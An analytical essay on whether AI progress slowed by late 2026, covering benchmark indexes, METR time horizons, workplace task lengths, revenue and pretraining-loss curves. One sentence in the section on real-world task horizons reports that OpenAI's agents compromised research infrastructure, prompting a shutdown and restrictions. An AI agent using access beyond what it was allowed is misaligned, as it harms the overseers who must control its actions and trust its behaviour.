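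The choice of curves matters even more for detecting a plateau. Only two of the eight, the reasoning split and the broken line, could represent a slowdown, because Epoch required the others to be straight or bend upward. None was an S-curve. The study is good evidence that progress on these measures had sped up by early 2026, but it can't show whether reasoning models are in the steep part of their own S-curve.

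### A product of S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) think that may well be the case. They analyzed 15 record-setting models in METR's data, the latest from November 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons and found that its inflection point, after which absolute gains shrink, had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

The method makes that result fragile. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its exponential to their logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, a 10 percent error on a 160-minute horizon counts as 256 (16 squared), while predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon, a 100 percent error, counts as only 16. The few newest models therefore determine most of the curve, and a short stretch of recent data usually looks fairly straight, as the middle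 of an S-curve does.

Later measurements also contradict the single S-curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be around four hours. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was about twice that ceiling. METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in the meantime, but the added tasks are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

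Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which capability is a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The fit determines the constants γ₁ and γ₂. The idea is that reasoning multiplies the usefulness of a good base model, so a new technology can keep overall growth looking exponential after an older one levels off. In the fit, the base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own on June 6, 2026.

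This model fits METR's data with a smaller squared error than METR's exponential (204 against 340). Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair, because their model has more adjustable numbers, the two fits minimized different errors, and they tested both on the same data used to fit them. Epoch's method of predicting later models would be a better test, but 15 models are few for a curve with this many parts.

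The forecasts of this model and of METR's exponential stay close together until about July 3, 2026, so METR's original chart, which ended in May, couldn't distinguish between them. Both forecasts seem to have been too low by May. With a doubling every seven months, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to about 6.6 hours by May 2026, which is below METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The fitted model therefore underestimated progress before the period in which it predicts a plateau.

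The plateau comes from the choice of curves. If every component has a ceiling and nobody adds a new component, the product must level off, and the data can only affect the estimate of when. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come. An earlier paper, *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), has a similar limitation. It adds S-curves together, puts the fastest point of the current wave around 2024, and predicts a decline around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears. If analysts may add another S-curve whenever progress continues, no result can contradict the theory, so a testable forecast has to fix the number of components in advance.

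They prove that a product of similar, evenly spaced S-curves grows more and more slowly as its parts level off one by one. If two parts each start out growing 10 percent a month, the product grows about 20 percent a month at first, about 10 percent after one part levels off, and hardly at all after both do. The doubling time should therefore lengthen before a plateau of this kind.

### What would count as evidence

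The figures in this table assume a starting pace of about 14 ECI points a year (Epoch's estimate for reasoning models) and a time horizon that doubles every four months.

| Observation | Evidence for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best models of several developers gain three ECI points or fewer in a year, on tests that still have room | Plateau | The gain is within the error of a single score |
| The time horizon barely grows for a year, though the test includes much longer tasks | Plateau | Continued doubling would have raised it eightfold |
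| Many unsaturated tests flatten at once, including ones outside mathematics and programming | Plateau | One test's ceiling couldn't cause this |
| The ECI gains about seven points a year for a year or more | Slowdown | The shortfall is larger than the usual error |
| The doubling time lengthens to eight months across several models, and the ECI agrees | Slowdown | Pooling models reduces error, and the ECI draws on other tests |
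| Scores on one benchmark level off near 100 percent, or lower if it has faulty questions | Neither | The test has run out of room |
| One release disappoints, or six months pass without a record | Neither | Models vary, and companies may withhold stronger ones |
| The time horizon makes its largest gain ever in hours | Neither | An exponential does this constantly, and an S-curve does it up to its midpoint |
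| An S-curve fits past data better than an exponential | Neither | Fitting known data is easy, and the two curves start out alike |
| Models do much worse at real work than on tests | Neither | A gap at one moment says nothing about the pace |

The last row would change if somebody repeatedly measured performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks its models complete 80 percent of the time. He argues that this length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That would be a slowdown only if performance on real work had grown faster before June.

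## Has measured progress slowed?

By this standard, a slowdown would mean gaining about seven points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, half the recent pace. Nothing like that had happened by September 2026. The table gives the best score at the end of each year. The last row is Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra, and the others come from the data Epoch used for its September trend analysis.

| Date | Best model so far | ECI | Gain since the row above |
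|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 11.9, in eight months |

The 2024 gain includes the one-time jump that came with the first reasoning models, so the smaller gain in 2025 doesn't show a slowdown. Since that jump, the record has risen at a steady pace of just under 15 points a year. It rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

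### The index since GPT-4

Epoch fits separate lines to the two kinds of model, and gets 6 points a year for those without reasoning and 14 for those with it. In another analysis, it ignored the kind of model and looked for the date when the trend changed. It found that the best score on the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster that October. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so they can't fully explain the index's acceleration if it really began in April. But that date is uncertain, because the record-setting models of that spring were only a point or two apart, well within the error of their scores.

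Developers other than OpenAI were still improving their models in March 2024, although the index could easily have seemed to show a plateau. GPT-4 had held first place for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record, and Claude 3 Opus had just passed it by 0.3 points. But Anthropic's best model had gained seven points since the previous July.

Epoch's trend line for reasoning models is at 165.3 in early September 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, slightly above the line and well inside the interval. The line reaches 170 by the end of December, so a best score still near 167 then would be mildly disappointing but would not yet break the trend.

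Another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, covers the autumn. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives its November results: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's cheaper new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 57, about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra. Gains on this index can't be compared with gains on the ECI because the two use different scales.

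The costs changed more than the scores. A task on this index cost an average of $6.24 with September's Astra, $4.00 with its successor and $1.01 with Sol. OpenAI's price for September's level of performance fell by about 84 percent in eleven weeks. Lower prices let users pay for more attempts or longer reasoning, which often raises scores, though they don't make the model itself more capable.

All these scores come from models that can write out their reasoning. In Ge and colleagues' fitted model, base capability without reasoning should have been leveling off by 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests that idea more directly. The team made Astra answer without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and estimated the length of the tasks it could then complete half the time. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team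 had expected models to pass 7 minutes only by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but it's hard to reconcile with a base ability that had nearly stopped growing.

These indexes also barely cover some abilities. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts, and concluded that they struggle to learn from experience. That result may already be dated, because Astra came out two months later and was far better than earlier models at learning the games in ARC-AGI-3. It's still a warning that an average can rise while a particular skill hardly improves.

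### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon has grown quickly at both of the success rates that METR reports.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

At 80 percent, the horizon grew by a factor of almost 390 in three years, doubling about every four months on average.

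METR has published several other doubling times, partly because it changed the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of existing models. Its estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These revisions made the trend steeper by lowering its start and raising its end, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend, but it still considers the larger set an improvement.

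| Models covered | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

People who quote different doubling times are therefore often describing the same models over different periods. The choice of period matters because a year of growth is five times larger in the last row than in the first. The 89-day figure is the least certain because it covers the shortest period. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, including that of Opus 4.6, which METR first estimated at more than 14 hours. A 20 percent cut is only a third of a doubling, so it can't turn rapid growth into slow growth.

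The newest values have a worse problem. METR warned in May, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because few of them are that long. Suppose only ten tasks were near the edge of a model's ability, and it had an even chance of passing each. It would pass between three and seven of them about nine times in ten. If it passed seven, the analyst would estimate a 70 percent success rate at that length. With the slope from the earlier example, the estimated horizon would be 2.7 times too long, and with three passes it would be 2.7 times too short. METR's actual interval for Mythos was almost exactly that wide.

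The 80 percent horizon is more informative for now, because METR still has plenty of tasks in that range. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated Mythos's horizons before METR had measured them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate about 40 hours at 50 percent and 6 hours at 80 percent, and he called the 80 percent figure a key thing to watch. METR's chart later showed 4 hours. Mythos had improved a lot on Opus 4.6, but by less than Todd estimated, and he had warned that a single model could be a fluke.

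METR doesn't have the capacity to measure every release, so its record has gaps as well as wide margins of error. In its report on the November evaluations, Newsroom America said gains were continuing on tasks whose results can be verified. Progress on well-specified tasks sped up in 2024 and hadn't slowed by autumn 2026. The doubling time is probably between three and five months, and nobody can estimate it much more precisely.

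### Sixteen minutes of real work

The best reason to doubt that these curves represent progress in general is that the models reliably complete only much shorter tasks for AI companies' own staff. The technology writer Ramez Naam made this argument in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 21, 2026). OpenAI had published success rates for the tasks its researchers gave to AI agents, grouped by how long each would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculated from these charts that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Based on the models' ECI scores, he expected benchmark horizons 41 and 33 times longer. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

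The ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 6.2 hours for Google and 8.8 hours for OpenAI. Naam got from index points to hours with a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling. We can check this by starting from Mythos, with its 4 hours and an ECI that outsiders estimated at about 161:

horizon = 4 hours × 2^((ECI − 161) ÷ 5)

The formula gives 9.2 hours for GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, so Naam's figure for OpenAI roughly matches his rule. The rule is less certain, because it dates from the index's launch and nobody has tested it on scores as high as those of the newest models. A three-point error in a model's ECI would also change the result by a factor of 1.5.

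But the gap doesn't depend on the rule. Without any conversion, Mythos's 4-hour benchmark horizon is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Mythos is also older than the models OpenAI was using by October.

Some of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base task lengths on people with different levels of expertise. METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field could often finish much faster, perhaps up to ten times. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how fast its own researchers work, a tenfold difference would reduce the factor of 33 to about 3. We don't know whether they do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system read the records of the agents' work and estimated how long a human would take, but the post doesn't specify that human's level of expertise.

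Another part of the gap comes from the tasks, because whoever writes a benchmark task has to state everything the model needs and confirm that a solution exists. In real work, a researcher may ask for something vague or impossible, or the agent's tools may break. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for these problems, so it is higher than the figure OpenAI reports. He says uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

 

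The size of such an allowance matters more than one might expect. Let q be the share of tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length:

overall success = (1 − q) × success on doable tasks

On the earlier example curve, where a model has a 50 percent horizon of 256 minutes, the 80 percent horizon changes like this:

| Share of tasks that fail regardless | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52 minutes |
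| 5% | 37 minutes |
| 10% | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 10 minutes |
| 20% | None |

If one request in ten is bound to fail, the horizon falls by more than half, and if one in five is, no model can reach 80 percent at any task length. A capable model can therefore have a low workplace horizon. But OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably left out some of the messiest work. Including that work could widen the gap.

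Naam reports that the workplace horizon also grew more slowly than the benchmark horizon from June to October. Hopeless requests can't explain this if their share stayed the same, because the horizon in the example would then double whenever the benchmark horizon did. A change in the work could explain it. OpenAI says its researchers handed over more complex and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so a one-hour task in October may have been harder than a one-hour task in June.

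Those months were also unusual. On July 20, the company shut down the service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, then restored it with heavy restrictions. In August it moved Astra into more secure environments, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week. OpenAI also changed its method of measurement between its September and November posts. At one doubling every four months, the whole period is only long enough for about one doubling.

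OpenAI's September post shows that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. Agents also completed tasks of four to eight hours, though more than half of these successes needed at least one human intervention. The 16-minute figure therefore measures how long an agent can be trusted to work alone, but understates the length of tasks it can contribute to.

On this evidence, AI still seems to be improving at real research work, but from a much lower level than the benchmarks suggest. Naam may be right that the improvement is slower, but four disrupted months at one company aren't enough to establish that, and Google has published data for only one period.

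### Code, revenue and chips

Activity inside OpenAI has grown faster than its demonstrated results. Before June 2026, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days.

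Researchers also wrote code faster and ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with these numbers. Its computing power also grew, which would allow more experiments even without better agents. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced, and as code takes less effort to write, the work that agents can't do becomes a larger share of the total work.

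Workers' own impressions are a weak substitute for measured output. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI had made them.

Todd prefers revenue as a measure of progress, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing 8 times a year. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in which company is largest. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times.

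In an invented example, one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then 222.5, then about 1,429. Its annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.4-fold, although neither company's growth has sped up.

Anthropic's growth did speed up in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue tripled, a pace that would multiply it by 81 in a year. Todd doubts this can last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. Rental prices for AI chips also suggest a shortage. They had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote.

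Demand for AI was therefore still accelerating in the spring of 2026, so revenue gives no evidence that progress had slowed by then. But revenue measures what customers pay for access, and it can grow because more people use a model for the same tasks. It doesn't measure how much more finished work customers get for their money.

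## Are larger training runs still paying off?

Developers can build more capable models by pretraining larger ones on more text, or by adding post-training, longer reasoning and better tools afterwards. Capability scores reflect both, so rapid gains from one could hide a standstill in the other. Pretraining loss helps separate them because developers can measure it before post-training begins.

### A formula from 2022

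In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. The first term, 1.69, is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

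The formula suggested that developers had been building models too large for their training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. With about the same amount of computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99), and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

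The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with ten times as much can therefore increase both by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| Computation | Weights | Tokens | Second term | Third term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
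| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. Each removes about 29 percent of the remaining loss above the floor, but the second requires ten times as much additional compute as the first.

This doesn't show that gains in capability shrink too. The formula only predicts the average loss, which a new skill may hardly affect, as in the earlier example of four-digit sums. The second drop could therefore bring more new skills than the first, or fewer.

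The constants also turned out to be wrong. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published formula didn't fit them well. Their fit puts the floor at 1.82 and gives losses of 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89 for the three rows. The gains still diminish, but the correction raised the floor by 0.13, which is slightly more than the drop in loss the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. It also narrowed the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. Estimating how far loss can still fall is evidently much harder than predicting the result of the next training run.

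### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

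Sutskever still believed that predicting text can teach a model to reason. But at a conference that December, he said pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. He argued that the supply of human text wasn't growing, even though computing power still was.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pretraining computation at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

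| Test (percent correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o, so the larger training run did improve capability. But a far cheaper model had learned to reason in writing, and so beat GPT-4.5 on both tests. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July 2025.

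The reports were therefore right that an extra dollar was better spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. They were much weaker evidence that making models larger had stopped improving their text prediction. Outsiders couldn't check that, because the leading companies kept their models' prediction error secret.

### Thirteen models on one test

OpenAI ended that secrecy about its own models on November 22, 2026, when it published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured each one before post-training. The test text was what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI links particular losses to particular abilities:

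| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| The model behind its first groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open research problems |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

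In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to pretraining loss over time, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The first line understates the standstill. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. So most of the slow decline comes from the very start of the series.

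So the reports of late 2024 described a real slowdown at OpenAI, where pretraining loss hardly improved for almost three years. Yet the company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 29 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration in capability to 2024, in the middle of that period. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in these years almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size.

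Those gains still depended on pretraining. OpenAI says it developed reasoning models because GPT-4 could already make good use of written steps. According to the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. On this account, OpenAI spent nearly three years learning to use the pretraining it had done by 2023.

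After February 2026, the loss fell seven times as fast as before, but capability didn't speed up nearly as much. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about 18 points a year in the first eight months of 2026. That is at most one and a half times its pace in 2025, and errors of a few points in the scores could account for much of the difference. Forecasts of capability based on loss would have been too low before 2026 and probably too high afterwards.

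### Why did the loss start falling faster?

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems doing its research. The company is describing its own success, but fairly modestly, since it mainly credits work that people began years earlier.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, makes that account more specific in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that two years of delayed improvements arrived almost at once. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI had meanwhile acquired far more computing power than its pretraining runs were using, so it could follow Spud with larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates suggest that the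 very largest runs take three to four months, which is consistent with the five or six months gw counts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. One piece of evidence predates the dispute. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was fixing problems with a new pretraining method as it developed a model code-named Garlic. That makes it less likely that people invented the story of a backlog afterwards to fit the chart.

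If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better measure of the underlying pace than either line. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 for the model that produced the mathematical results. If that model dates from about September 2026, the drop is 0.15 in three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. This is about twice the early slope and a little over a quarter of the recent one. The curve should also bend back toward that slower pace once OpenAI uses up its backlog, but nine months of data are too few to show whether it will.

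It is harder to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. A loss that falls faster over time could mean that each unit of computation reduces the loss more, or just that OpenAI used far more computation. To tell which, we would need the chart Raschka would like to see, the same one with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

Even that chart might not cleanly separate the gains from better methods and larger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design called a mixture of experts saves 10 percent of the computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Such a method contributes little until a company builds the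 larger computer, and it also makes that computer more useful.

Davidson describes an experiment that would help show how much new training methods contribute on their own. If a company's 2026 model uses three times as much computation as its 2025 model, and the old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match it, the new methods seem to be worth a factor of 3.3. But the company could also train a model with the new methods and only the 2025 amount of computation. If the old methods needed 2.5 times that amount to match this model, the new methods would be worth 2.5 on their own, and the rest of the 3.3 would come from using them at a larger scale. OpenAI may well have such results, but its post doesn't include them.

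The gains credited to better methods may also come mostly from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text gave the same results with 12 times less computation, and the newer recipes with 3.7 times less. Their runs used no more than 10^19 arithmetic operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's, so the relative gains from text and recipes could easily differ in a leading model.

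### Could the measurement be at fault?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but concedes that it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits there is little held-out data.

A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring any one of them. If it contains unusually difficult files, all 13 models are tested on them. But a small set can overrepresent a kind of code that newer models predict well.

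A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a list of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubled the list with GPT-4o in 2024. A longer list contains longer tokens, so a text splits into fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. For instance, if the new list cut the code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91:

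0.91 ÷ 0.95 = 0.96

OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, the chart understates the improvement after GPT-4. In this example, a later model with a reported loss of 0.91 would predict the text as well as one that scored 0.865 with the old list. Spreading that 0.045 difference over the slow period would raise the early slope from 0.022 to about 0.036 a year, making the later slope about four times as steep instead of seven. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss began falling quickly in 2026.

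The choice of text is a more serious concern. Patel and Han avoided judging their models by loss on a fixed text, because a model has an advantage when its training data resemble that text. OpenAI's test consists of program code. If the company put more code into its newer models' training data, their loss on this test would fall even if they had improved little at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. OpenAI acknowledges a version of the problem when it says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they were trained on. It says it chose its own codebase because it relies most on those numbers.

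Other evidence suggests that the newer models are stronger in general. GPT-6 Astra handled much longer tasks than forecast, even when researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning. The model with a loss of 0.76 solved research problems in mathematics, a subject that has little to do with OpenAI's codebase. Post-training contributed to both results, so they can't confirm the exact slope, but they make it unlikely that the drop in 2026 comes mainly from the choice of test text.

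OpenAI could settle much of this by also publishing the losses on ordinary prose, and by reporting loss per character instead of per token. A bend that appeared in both measurements would be hard to attribute to the tokenizer or to extra code.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own pretraining losses on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) plots Anthropic's losses beside OpenAI's, and both fall over time. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws. We can't compare the heights of two developers' loss curves, but the decline at both companies shows that pretraining progress isn't unique to OpenAI or its codebase.

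Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more reserved about using it to set a limit on AI development, and he points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. This matters because almost none of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have counted toward a limit based on loss alone.

The two companies' capability scores also began rising faster at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

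That argument is about capability, but gw's explanation of the loss curve is similar. In both, a company's progress speeds up when it starts using a delayed improvement. A steep or flat stretch at one company may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the whole industry will improve. OpenAI's pretraining standstill is weak evidence of what Google or Anthropic achieved in the same years.

### How close is the floor?

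By late 2026, OpenAI's newer training runs were clearly achieving lower loss. How long that can continue depends partly on the lowest loss possible, and OpenAI says it doesn't know what that is for its code.

Hoffmann's formula can show how much this matters by giving the increase in computation that a developer would need without better methods or data. The figures assume that every tenfold increase in computation removes 29 percent of the loss above the floor, as it did in the table for Chinchilla. They are only an illustration, because nobody has shown that this holds for OpenAI's code.

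| Floor | To go from 0.91 to 0.76 | To go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 85 times | 24 times |
| 0.7 | about 4,500 times | Impossible |

OpenAI could reach a loss of 0.70 with a moderately larger computer if the floor is 0.3, but if the floor is 0.6, it would need 24 times as much computation or methods that save an equivalent amount. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, but this straight-line projection doesn't include a floor and must eventually fail.

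OpenAI expects new and transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though it can't say which abilities. It also expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. There is some logic to this, because once a model predicts the easy tokens, most of the remaining avoidable errors are on tokens that require knowledge or reasoning. But OpenAI offers no measurements of capability near the floor, and it can't have any if it doesn't know where the floor is.

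If the claim is right, a flattening loss curve would be a poor warning of a plateau. The curve would flatten whether OpenAI's training runs had stopped working or had worked so well that little was left to learn from predictable patterns in the text. Telling these cases apart would require testing what the models can do.

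## What could stop progress?

Developers may be unable to carry out larger training runs even if those runs would still improve models. A run needs text, chips, electricity and a great deal of money. Companies can also decide to wait, as several did in 2026.

### Is the text running out?

According to the formula behind Chinchilla, a developer with ten times as much computation should use about three times as much text, but people don't write that fast. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. They forecast that the two would be about equal between 2026 and 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, which they do to make the models cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that leading models go up to 100 times beyond the recommended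 ratio of text to model size.

Using up the public text wouldn't end training. Developers can train on the same text again, though dozens of passes give worse results than training on a larger collection of lower quality. They can also add images, audio and video. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), a study for Epoch AI, estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, after allowing for quality and repetition. Even the low figure is more than 20 times the number of tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model. But the high figure is 50 times the low one, so the estimate is not a precise forecast.

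Villalobos and colleagues suggest three ways for progress to continue without more human text: synthetic data, transfer from fields where data are plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token. Training on synthetic text is already routine. A related technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce an ability, but a larger model must have that ability first.

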